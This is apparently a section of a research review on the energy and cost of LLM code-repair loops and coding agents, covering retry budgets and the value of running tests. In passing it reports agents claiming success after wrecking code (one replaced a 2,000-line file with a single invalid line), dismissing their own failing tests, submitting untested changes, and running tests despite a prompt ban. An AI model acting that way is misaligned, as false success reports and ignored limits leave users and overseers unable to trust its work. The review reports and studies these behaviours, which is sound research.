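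No published study appears to measure energy round by round in a loop that repairs code until it passes its tests. The closest studies measure coding agents turn by turn. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reads the graphics card's energy counter for every model call and finds that output tokens account for most of the energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measures the whole machine's energy while an agent with Qwen3.8-27B works on SWE-bench Verified. Readings from the graphics card alone missed about 44% of that energy, partly because the main processor keeps working while the agent runs commands and tests. Energy per turn tended to rise during a run because the turns took longer, while average power hardly changed. If repair rounds behave the same way, a fixed 700 J per round understates the later ones.

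### A measured loop on short problems

Emami and colleagues come closest to measuring a whole repair loop directly, but their loop was designed to speed up code rather than correct it. Eleven open models each wrote a program for each of the 1,000 EffiBench problems, then revised it over five rounds. In each round, the software ran the program, recorded how much time and memory every line used, and sent these figures to the model. A revision replaced the previous version only if it passed the visible tests, and hidden tests graded the final program.

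Running all 1,000 problems took between 0.47 and 6.50 MJ (million joules), depending on the model and its settings. Qwen3.5-4B used 0.87 MJ, or about 145 J per call if every problem took six calls. The per-call figure is low partly because the model is small and the server processed many problems together.

The next table shows the energy divided by the number of correct programs for four Qwen models with default settings. The last column shows the extra energy used per extra correct program, compared with the model in the row above.

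| Model | Energy (MJ) | Correct (%) | Energy per correct program (J) | Energy per additional correct program (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.87 | 51.3 | 1,700 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.60 | 66.8 | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.31 | 78.6 | 2,900 | 6,100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.43 | 81.0 | 7,900 | 170,000 |

The 35B model needs much less energy than the 27B model because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Replacing it with the 27B model for every problem would yield about 24 more correct programs for 4.1 MJ. Using the 27B model only for the roughly 214 problems that the 35B model fails to solve should yield at least as many. If those problems took an average amount of energy, this would add about 1.4 MJ, or at most 57,000 J per additional correct program. This approach would also require tests that reliably identify the failures.

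A setting that lowers total energy can raise the energy per correct program. Emami and colleagues halved the maximum answer length to 1,024 tokens, which cut each model's energy use by between 5 and 72%. Qwen3.5-4B used 5% less energy, and its results hardly changed. Nemotron-Cascade used 61% less energy, but its share of correct programs fell from 43.2% to 4.8%, presumably because the limit cut off many answers before the code was complete. Its energy per correct program therefore rose from about 3,800 to 13,300 J.

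These figures can't show which of the five rounds were worth running. The study gives one energy total for all rounds, and the loop kept revising programs that were already correct.

### When does faster code repay the energy?

A loop that speeds up working code can in principle recover its energy when people run that code. Emami and colleagues calculate the break-even point as

`N = energy used by the loop / (number of programs * energy saved per run)`

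where N is the number of times each program has to run. GLM-4.6V-Flash with the shorter answer limit used 0.474 MJ and produced about 90 correct programs, or roughly 5,300 J each. A run of its code took on average 0.05 J less than a run of the human solution. Each program would therefore have to run about 100,000 times to repay the loop.

That was the quickest break-even in the study. In 38 of the 44 combinations of model and settings, the final code used 6% to 638% more energy per run than the human solution, so running it could never offset the energy used to produce it. The other six had a median break-even point of about 210,000 runs, and three of them solved less than 13% of the problems.

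The human solutions were a demanding standard because they were top-rated entries from a programming forum. The revised code used less energy than the model's first version in 34 of the 44 combinations, but the average saving was only 0.09 J per run. Emami and colleagues also cite an earlier study that measured savings against the model's original code and found break-even points from under 100 to more than 200,000 runs. The break-even point was lowest for very wasteful code, whose energy use fell from 318 to 2.6 J per run after revision.

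### A small model with retries or a large model once?

Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, compared the two options on mathematics problems, without running any code. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a solution to each problem, criticised it in a second call and revised it in up to three more. The larger GPT-4.1 attempted each problem in a single call. The table gives the results for 100 problems of medium difficulty. Energy per correct answer is the energy per problem divided by the accuracy.

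| Model | Calls | Accuracy (%) | Energy per problem (Wh) | Energy per correct answer (Wh) | CO2 equivalent per problem (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 44 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2 | 52 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 165 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 | 59 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 236 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 55 | 0.83 | 1.51 | 314 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5 | 57 | 1.04 | 1.82 | 391 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 60 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 354 |

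With three calls, the small model nearly matched GPT-4.1. It emitted 2.8 times as much carbon as it did with one call, but a third less than GPT-4.1. The pattern was the same on a harder set, where the small model reached 32% with three calls and GPT-4.1 reached 33%. More calls brought no clear gain, and the small model cost more than GPT-4.1 at four calls and emitted more carbon at five.

Going from one small-model call to three took about 2.7 Wh per additional correct answer, and switching to GPT-4.1 took about 4.7 Wh. Both are far above the 0.50 Wh average for a single small-model call. A code loop with tests should use less energy per additional correct answer because it can stop once the tests pass, while Ruf and colleagues ran the full number of calls on every problem, even if the first answer was right.

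The small model's advantage depends on the assumed energy per token. The researchers multiplied the number of output tokens by an estimated 0.48 milliwatt-hours per token for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.19 for GPT-4.1. Those figures imply that three small-model calls wrote about 2.9 times as many tokens as one GPT-4.1 call. If GPT-4.1 actually uses less than 2.9 times as much energy per token as the small model, the single large call uses less energy.

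In a second experiment, Ruf and colleagues tested three models as coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agents could edit files and run code. The energy and price per resolved issue below are the averages per task divided by the share of tasks resolved.

| Model | Issues resolved (%) | Model calls per issue | Price per resolved issue ($) | Energy per resolved issue (Wh) | CO2 equivalent per resolved issue (mg) |
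|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0 | 54.4 | 0.49 | 9 | 511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 23.7 | 4.23 | 60 | 2,811 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 81.2 | 39.4 | 0.61 | 36 | 1,677 |

GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest carbon emissions per resolved issue, but it left three-quarters of the issues unresolved. Using GPT-5.3-codex instead would take about 48 Wh for each additional issue resolved. The carbon figures are all low because the calculation assumes Swedish electricity. They can't be compared with the figures for the mathematics problems, which assume Irish electricity.

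The main weakness of this comparison is that it counts no energy for input tokens, which made up more than 99% of all tokens. Reading a 20,000-token prompt with nothing cached takes about 400 J, by the formula from Krupp and colleagues in the previous section. If GPT-4.1-mini's 54 prompts averaged that length, reading them would use about 6 Wh per issue, versus the 2.3 Wh counted for its output. The total per resolved issue would rise from 9 to about 33 Wh, close to the 36 Wh for GPT-5.3-codex, which excludes the energy for reading its own prompts. Prompt caching would make this increase smaller, so the true ranking is uncertain.

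The sample is also small, with 45 to 48 issues per model from two software projects. It excludes issues on which an agent timed out or failed to finish, along with the energy used on those attempts.

### Failed runs on real codebases

Retries use energy without solving the task when the model is too weak for it. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) tested two small models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, in four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Each of the eight combinations attempted 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified three times, on a workstation with a modest graphics card. Average energy ranged from 23 to 216 kJ per run. Seven combinations solved nothing, so their energy per solved task is undefined.

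The exception was Qwen in a framework called AutoCodeRover, which solved an average of 2 of the 50 issues at 208 kJ per run. The energy per solved issue was therefore

`208 kJ / 0.04 = 5,200 kJ = 5.2 MJ`

or about 1.4 kWh. This figure is imprecise, since the number of solved issues varied from one to three between repetitions. It also excludes the power the workstation draws when idle. Adding about 54 watts for the 24 minutes of an average run raises the result to about 7.2 MJ.

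Much of the energy went into loops that made no progress. According to Tripathy and colleagues, AutoCodeRover let the model repeatedly submit the same failing test script or faulty tool call. Low energy use could also reflect failure. Some runs of another framework ended early because the prompt had become too long for the model. Others reported success after damaging the code, for example by replacing a 2,000-line file with a single invalid line.

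A more capable model running on a laptop used about a hundredth as much energy per solved issue. In *AgentStop*, a study of stopping agents early, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) first let an agent with Qwen3-Coder-30B run normally on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 94 issues, using an average of 1.47 Wh each, and failed on 406, using an average of 3.00 Wh each. The total energy for all 500 runs comes to 14.4 Wh per solved issue. About 90% of it went to failed runs, so counting only successful runs would understate the energy per solved issue by a factor of about ten. Hardware accounts for part of the difference from the 1.4 kWh above, and the tasks were not exactly the same.

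Because failures weigh so heavily, making each call cheaper can make each solution more expensive. Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, tested this with Devstral Small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, stored at different levels of precision. The agents worked on 16 tasks, half of them SWE-bench issues and half data analysis, with up to four agents at a time sharing one graphics card. When the researchers replayed identical calls, the 4-bit version used 23 to 25% less energy than the 8-bit version. When the agents worked freely, the 4-bit version used 24% more energy in total and completed 17% fewer tasks:

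`1.24 / 0.83 = 1.49`

It therefore used 49% more energy per completed task, 133 kJ compared with 89 kJ. These figures include idle power and the main processor.

One task shows where some of the extra energy went. Both versions called a tool to fit a statistical model but included an argument it did not accept. After the error message, the 8-bit version removed the argument and finished the task in four turns and 395 tokens. The 4-bit version repeated the invalid call until it reached the 250-turn limit, writing 17,735 tokens. Abkin and colleagues picked this pair of runs after the experiment, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

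The order reversed on a card with half as much memory. With up to four agents, the 4-bit version used 54% less energy per completed task than the 8-bit version, which left too little room for the agents' stored context, so the server had to interrupt requests. Energy per token did not predict energy per completed task. On the larger card, the set-up chosen for its low energy per token used 46% more energy per completed task than the best set-up that met the study's targets for speed and success.

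*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that more elaborate agents also tend to use more energy per run, across several developer tasks and types of hardware. The set-up that used the least energy was usually simple.

### Older repair tools

Automatic repair tools used a lot of energy before chat models existed. For *Energy Consumption of Automated Program Repair* (2022), Martinez, Martínez-Fernández and Franch connected a power meter to a server and ran ten traditional tools and ten small language models on Java bugs from Defects4J. The tools generate candidate patches and test them but do not send error messages back to a model. The researchers recorded the energy used up to the first patch that passed the tests, excluding idle power, and then checked whether that patch was correct.

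The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the median energy by the number of passing patches and dividing by the number of correct patches.

| Tool | Passing patches | Correct patches | Median energy to a passing patch (J) | Energy per correct patch (J, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBar | 71 | 28 | 44,880 | 114,000 |
| SimFix | 40 | 21 | 9,457 | 18,000 |
| Nopol | 90 | 1 | 4,010 | 361,000 |
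| CodeGen 350M | 39 | 18 | 1,512 | 3,300 |

Nopol used the most energy per correct patch of the four tools, because only one of its 90 passing patches was correct. It seems efficient only if incorrect patches that pass the tests count as successes. CodeGen, the only language model in the table, had the advantage of being told where the bug was, while the traditional tools had to find it. All of these estimates are too low, because they leave out the energy spent on bugs for which a tool found no passing patch.

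### Compared with a human programmer

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, estimated that for 12 problems from the contest site Codeforces, coding with GPT-4 caused on average 33 times the carbon emissions of coding by hand. GPT-4 had one attempt and up to four repair rounds with error messages. If it still failed, it received a human-written hint and up to three more queries. The calculation then added the time a person would need to finish the work.

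GPT-4 solved only three of the 12 problems without a hint. The first attempts and repair rounds took about 52 queries, or about 17 for each problem solved without a hint.

The factor of 33 depends mostly on an estimate of training energy. The study assumes 11 Wh per query, of which 8.8 Wh is a share of the energy used to train GPT-4. The researchers estimated that share from the number of queries the model might answer in its lifetime, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Without the training share, the factor falls to about seven.

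For the human programmer, Cheung and colleagues count only the energy used by a laptop, not the screen, the office or anything else the programmer uses. The laptop draws about 4 watts, so it uses 2 Wh in the 27 minutes an average problem takes. To use no more energy than that, the AI-assisted process would have to keep each query to about 0.13 Wh, or 480 J. One repair round run alone on a 7-billion-parameter model uses an estimated 700 J, though a small model on a busy server can use well under 480 J.

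## Do coding agents gain from running tests as often as they do?

When fixing bugs in well-known Python projects, coding agents probably don't gain from running tests as often as they do. In the largest controlled comparison, two commercial agents solved nearly as many tasks without running tests as with them, and one used less than half as many tokens without them. Running code helps more when someone else supplies good tests or when the task is unfamiliar.

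### How an agent's loop differs

In a coding agent, the model decides when to run the tests and when to stop, whereas a simple repair loop leaves these decisions to software outside the model. The agent can run the project's existing tests, write new ones, print the value of a variable or submit its code without running anything. It can also ignore a failed test or keep editing after the tests pass.

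Testing improves the final code only if several steps go right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measures three of them separately: whether the agent checks its solution, whether the check gives the right verdict, and whether the agent recovers from an error. One of its measures is the reliability of a passing check:

`P(solution is correct | the agent's check found no error)`

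This probability is 1 by definition in a simple loop that uses the grading tests, but it may be lower when an agent writes its own checks.

Many of the tests that agents write do not report a pass or a failure. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, counted the statements in test files that agents wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 value-printing statements and 5 assertions. The model has to judge for itself whether a printed value is right.

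### The same agents with and without execution

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*To Run or Not to Run*, 2026) first analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. Agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task across 19 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. GPT-5.2 in a minimal agent ran tests 2.0 times per task, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands ran them 18.7 times.

The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of the same name) with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Each agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified under five conditions, which makes 3,000 runs:

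- **No execution:** the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the software that the project depends on was missing.
- **Budget of 1 or 3** (two conditions): a test run cost one point and a script 0.3 points, but nothing enforced the limit.
- **Cost reminder:** the agent could run anything, but the prompt pointed out that each run had a cost.
- **Unrestricted:** the prompt set no limits.

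The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | Benchmark | No execution | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
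| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Forbidding execution lowered the two commercial agents' success rates by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. It cut Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and its running time by about half. Codex's token use fell by only 14% and 1%, respectively. Codex used about 470,000 tokens per task even without running tests, so test output added relatively little.

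Claude Code solved 127 of the 200 tasks without execution and 131 with it. With execution, it used 19.3 million more tokens, or about 4.8 million per additional solution, compared with about 104,000 per solved task without execution. Banning execution also removes the need to maintain a working installation of every project, and the token counts don't include that work.

OpenCode did best with a budget of one test run. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's short context of 65,000 tokens, which long test output can fill. With unrestricted execution, OpenCode produced a patch on only 106 of the 200 tasks, compared with 150 under the budget of one. But under that budget it still attempted 11 to 13 test runs per task, about as many as with no limit, and it didn't use fewer tokens. The benefit may therefore have come from the wording of the prompt, which also warned that unused budget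 was a "wasted opportunity".

### Why the test runs changed so little

In 54 to 66% of the commercial agents' runs, the agent edited the code only once, whether or not it could run tests. The agents also didn't need execution to find the right file. On tasks they solved both with and without it, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition.

Tests also failed to expose many of the wrong fixes. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and on which it had tested its patch. At least one of the agent's test runs had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. However, a single pass counts even if the test had little to do with the bug or a later test failed. OpenCode tested its patch on only about half of the tasks it failed both ways, and at least one test passed on only 11% of those.

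*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a codebase in stages, makes a stricter comparison by grouping runs on the same task and stage. In each of 161 groups, some agents ended with a passing test of their own and others with a failing one. The code passed the hidden tests for the new feature 52.9% of the time after a passing test and 47.9% after a failing one. The agents usually dismissed their failing tests.

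An agent's test can pass because it checks the wrong thing. *RepoClean* (2026) asked agents to remove obsolete code, and in one run the model Kimi deleted a method that the program still needed. Kimi's own test passed because it checked only that the method was gone. One of the benchmark's tests then called the method and failed.

Agents can also submit code that they changed after their last test. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 15 of the 249 failed submissions they examined from their engineering tasks.

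### How much do these results prove?

Each comparison used only 100 tasks, too few for a non-significant result to rule out a modest difference. Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. Across both commercial agents and both benchmarks, 21 tasks succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of -1.7 to +4.2 points for the benefit of execution.

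Despite the ban, Claude Code attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and roughly half of those gave a usable result. When the researchers blocked test commands in the software itself, Claude Code solved 63 of the Verified tasks, compared with 67 with unrestricted execution.

The models may also have memorized some of the fixes, which would make testing much less useful. The tasks come from popular Python projects such as Django. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, the model that Codex used here, could reproduce the exact human fix for one Django task from a short hint.

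Lin and colleagues give two arguments against memorisation as an explanation, but neither rules it out. First, Claude Code wrote the same patch with and without execution only 24% of the time, and Codex only 1%. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. Second, the training data of OpenCode's model predate SWE-bench Verified. But Verified's tasks come from a benchmark released in 2023, and their fixes were already public then, so the model may still have seen them. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that a benefit from execution would have been hard to detect.

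The experiment by Chen and colleagues used all 500 Verified tasks but changed only whether agents wrote new test files. The agents could still run existing tests.

| Model | Added instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | -3.7% | -1.5% |
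| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | -49.0% | -43.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | -32.9% | -14.0% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is significant, though the result for Kimi is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points. Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks overall and used about 12.6 million fewer input tokens for each task in that drop. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 tasks it had failed in the other condition and failed 27 it had solved. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so it's unclear how many of these changes would have occurred between two identical runs.

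### Using a debugger

In October 2026, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues tested how much a debugger helps coding agents, using GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B (*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, 2026). They inserted 610 single-line faults into short Python solutions to coding exercises, then rewrote the faulty programs in five ways that did not change their behaviour. The agents had to name the faulty line but not fix it.

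The table shows the results for the 3,022 rewritten programs. In the "optional" setting, agents could run the code or use the debugger. In the "encouraged" setting, they were also prompted to gather evidence with these tools before answering.

| Model | Tools | Faults located (%) | Tokens per run | Cost per 1,000 runs ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 96.7 | 2,000 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Optional | 98.2 | 3,300 | 0.38 |
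| GPT-6 Luna | Encouraged | 98.8 | 55,000 | 1.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 99.9 | 1,700 | 3.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Optional | 99.9 | 4,900 | 5.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Encouraged | 99.9 | 32,200 | 13.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 97.9 | 5,000 | 7.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Optional | 99.1 | 38,300 | 18.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Encouraged | 99.2 | 73,500 | 26.06 |

On the original and rewritten programs, encouraging tool use multiplied token use by 18 to 30 for the two OpenAI models and by 11 to 15 for Qwen. Costs rose less, by a factor of 3.3 to 5.7, because of prompt caching. Running time rose by a factor of 5.3 to 7.7.

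Luna located more faults when the tools were optional, at an added cost of about 0.4 cents per additional fault. It located a few more when encouraged to use them, at about 20 cents each. Sol gained nothing from the tools, although it ran code in 98% of the runs where this was optional.

The tools helped most where the code was hard to read. Many of the errors that Luna and Qwen made without tools came from conditions rewritten as double negatives, which they wrongly identified as the fault. Running the program shows that such a condition works. But execution doesn't explain all of Luna's gain. When tools were optional, Luna used none in 88% of runs, and those runs accounted for almost half of its improvement.

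These programs had precise descriptions, and the prompt told the agents that there was exactly one bug. Finding a bug in a large codebase with a vague description may depend far more on running the code.

### Repeating the same tests

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for obvious waste in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a minimal agent with each of three models. The ranges below cover these four combinations.

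| Behaviour | Tasks affected (%) | Share of cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving code that the agent had already retrieved | 64–92 | 5.0–11.4 |
| Writing a nearly identical script again | 21–68 | 1.0–9.6 |
| Rerunning the same tests without a new patch | 50–83 | 0.8–5.4 |

In one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times without changing its patch and got the same module error every time. Agents often repeated tests because they hadn't worked out how to run the project's test suite, because the output was cut off, or because they kept reconsidering the same diagnosis.

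Identical reruns use too few tokens to explain why Claude Code used so many fewer without execution. Most of the saving must come from avoiding other runs, their output and the work that follows them. The saving in money may also differ from the saving in tokens. Claude Code used about 0.9 million tokens per task in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but only about 160,000 with unrestricted execution in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which probably didn't count text read from the cache.

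Written guidance can reduce the waste. Hu and colleagues gave the agents seven general rules, such as reusing scripts and rerunning tests only after a code change or new evidence. On 200 further Verified tasks, the rules cut the cost of the minimal agent with Sonnet 4.6 by 42%, with almost no change in its success rate. Claude Code's cost fell by 14%, but its success rate also fell by 1.5 points. On harder tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the minimal agent's cost fell by 33% and Claude Code's by only 1.5%. The rules covered all three kinds of waste, so these savings do not come from fewer test runs alone.

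*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar but narrower effect. In a project whose instructions warned that tests were expensive, agents ran the full test suite less often, with no measurable change in correctness.

### Why simple loops gain more

The gain from testing depends on how many wrong programs it helps to fix and how many correct ones the agent breaks:

`gain = w * d * f - (1 - w) * b`

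Here w is the share of first attempts that are wrong, d the share of those that the tests detect, f the share of detected failures that the model fixes, and b the share of correct programs that it breaks.

In Arimbur's HumanEval experiment, 20% of first attempts failed, and the loop repaired 52% of them. The same tests guided the loop and graded the result, so d was 1 and b was 0. The gain was 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.104, or 10.4 percentage points.

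For Claude Code, the runs without execution can stand in for first attempts. Without execution, Claude Code failed 73 of the 200 tasks. With execution, it solved 15 of those 73, so d * f was about 0.21, but it failed 11 of the 127 tasks it had solved without execution, so b was about 0.09. These changes nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of 4 tasks, or 2 percentage points. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance.

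How much an agent gains from running tests depends largely on where the tests come from. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified in a fixed loop that tested every patch and returned reports on the failures to the model. It solved 94.3% of the tasks with the benchmark's human-written tests and 68.0% with tests that a model had written. On tasks where all the model-written tests failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, the success rate was 93.3%, although these tasks may have been easier. Human-written tests also reduced the cost per solved task from about $6.06 to $1.07. However, the comparison favours the human-written tests because they were also used to grade the patches.

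Imperfect tests can still be useful. *REAgent* (2026) reports that its agent fixed more issues when it used generated tests, even though a considerable share of them were faulty.

A stronger model usually makes fewer mistakes at first, which leaves fewer for test feedback to fix. Daxerer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on 16 deliberately obscured programs, in which optional tools raised the repair rate of Qwen 3.6 from 78.0% to 94.8% but that of GPT-5.4 only from 91.3% to 91.7%. A high failure rate doesn't guarantee a gain, however. OpenCode failed about 90% of its tasks but gained nothing on average from unrestricted execution, because it rarely turned the feedback into a correct fix.

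Even strong models can benefit from execution feedback when the work is less familiar. In *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026), removing this feedback lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's result on SWE-bench from 97.0% to 93.8%, and its score on refactoring tasks (restructuring code without changing what it does) from 31.0 to 21.5. The paper's system splits a codebase among several components and needs feedback to decide which one should fix a failure, so an ordinary agent might lose less without it.

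*CheckerBench* (2026) tests agents on writing tools that find faults in other programs without running those programs. Agents had much lower pass rates when they could not see the results of running their tools. On the 43 tasks solved both with and without these results, agents averaged 45 turns with them and 63 without.

Testing cannot reveal a requirement that appears in neither the task nor the available tests. In one SWE-bench Verified task described by OpenAI, the agent must fix a missing solution in a mathematical function, but the hidden tests also cover two other issues with the same function, so an agent can test the requested fix thoroughly and still fail.

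Existing tests can supply some of the information an agent lacks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in the same codebase. Showing them the tests for earlier requests, but not those for the current one, raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The earlier tests helped the agents preserve existing behaviour and showed them names and conventions that the next request relied on.

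## How should a retry budget be set?

Another repair round is worth running as long as its chance of solving the task, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds its cost. On short problems, one or two rounds are often enough if a larger model can take over cheaply, but more are worthwhile if a person would otherwise have to do the work. After a few failed rounds, changing the method usually works better than repeating it.

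### The stopping rule

Let q_r be the share of the remaining tasks that round r solves, V the value of a solution, and c_r the cost of the round for one task. The round is worth making if

`q_r * V > c_r`

Value and cost can be in money, joules or minutes, as long as both use the same unit. The average number of model calls per task with a cap of r rounds is

`expected calls = 1 + u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_r`

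where u_i is the share of all tasks still unsolved before round i. With Arimbur's HumanEval counts, a cap of two rounds instead of four lowers the average from 2.08 calls to 1.60 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 1.26 to 1.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The table applies the rule to both models. The break-even value is the number of calls a solution must be worth to justify the round, assuming every call costs the same.

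| Round | Llama 3.1 8B: solved | Break-even value (calls) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: solved | Break-even value (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 54 | 5.4 | 15 of 22 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 of 44 | 11 | 0 of 7 | – |
| 3 | 1 of 40 | 40 | 1 of 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 of 39 | 39 | 0 of 6 | – |

Looking only one round ahead can make the rule stop too early. Flash solved nothing in round 2, so the rule would stop there and miss the problem that Flash solved in round 3. Rounds 2 and 3 together took 14 calls for one solution, so running both is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than 14 calls. Only seven problems were left, so this result depends on a single repair.

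### The price of the alternative

The value of a working program is often hard to state, but the price of getting it some other way is easier to find. Suppose that a task the loop fails to solve goes to a larger model or a person at price A, and that this alternative succeeds with probability s. A successful repair is then worth

`A + (1 - s) * V`

A successful repair saves the price of the alternative, A, and provides solutions the alternative would have missed. If the alternative always succeeds, a repair is worth only A, however valuable the program is.

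The next table gives the best cap for each model in that case, with the price of the alternative measured in calls to that model.

| Price of the alternative (calls) | Best cap, Llama 3.1 8B | Best cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 |

If a call costs 0.1 cents, a larger model at 2 cents per task costs as much as 20 calls. A programmer who needs ten minutes at $60 an hour costs $10, as much as 10,000 calls. Extra calls cost almost nothing compared with the programmer, so waiting time and false passes limit the number of retries more than money does. The caps in the table fit only HumanEval. A team can find its own caps by recording how many tasks each round solves.

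### When the tests may be wrong

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a stopping rule for loops whose tests sometimes accept wrong code or reject correct code. Let b be the probability that the current program is correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more round changes the probability of having a correct program by

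`G = (1 - b) * α - b * β`

Repair therefore helps only while b is below α / (α + β). If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the limit is 0.75. Suppose that b is 0.5 before testing, and that the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. A pass raises b to 0.82, which is above the limit, so the loop should stop. A failure lowers b to 0.11, and a repair would then raise it by about 26 percentage points. Because each round uses tokens, time and energy, the loop can require a minimum gain instead of any gain above zero.

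In a difficult set-up with school mathematics problems, this method's accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of five forced rounds of repair, and it used 0.72 rounds on average. But forced repair is a weak comparison, because in the worst case that Wu and colleagues measured, repairs made about 94% of correct answers wrong. The method also requires estimates of all the error rates, which become unreliable when the checker is barely better than chance.

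### A fixed cap

A fixed cap on the number of rounds requires no estimates. Kiecker and colleagues found most of the gain in the first three or four rounds, and gains fell off even faster in a test of a newer model. Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next up to ten tries at each of the 225 Aider Polyglot exercises, with its reasoning mode off. The model solved 90 exercises at the first attempt, 83 in the first repair round and 23 in the second. The other seven rounds solved only nine more and took 161 calls, or about 18 calls per solution, compared with 1.6 in the first repair round and 2.3 in the second.

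A cap of two would therefore have kept 196 of the 205 solutions. But it would have been too low for the ICPC contest problems that Tabassum and colleagues tested, where some pairs of models solved as many problems in the third round as in the second.

### Changing the method after a few failures

The model could still solve some of the exercises that remained after several tries. When Hudes turned on reasoning after four fast tries and allowed four more, three runs each solved 215 to 217 exercises instead of 205. In the first of these runs, the first try with reasoning solved 9 of the 24 remaining exercises, while the fifth fast try in the original run had solved 4 of 27.

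Clearing the conversation before the reasoning tries raised the total to 222 in one run and 219 in another. Switching after two fast tries gave similar totals, between 216 and 222, but took longer. Reasoning from the start was much slower still, with a median time to a solution of 2.5 minutes, compared with about 12 seconds in fast mode.

The gain from reasoning is larger than the variation between identical runs, which differed by up to four exercises. The benefit of clearing the conversation is less certain. Hudes also used the same exercises to choose when to switch, and ran the ten-try version only once.

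Experiments by Adnan and Kuhn and by Weiss and colleagues support starting afresh without changing mode, particularly after one or two failed repairs. According to *Continue or Restart?* (2026), restarting is justified only if a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed with the remaining budget. A task's difficulty alone is not enough reason to restart, because the task would be just as hard on a new attempt.

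### Handing the task to a stronger model

Trying a small model first saves money only if it solves enough tasks. If it costs c_s per task and solves a share p, and the large model costs c_l, the average cost is

`c_s + (1 - p) * c_l`

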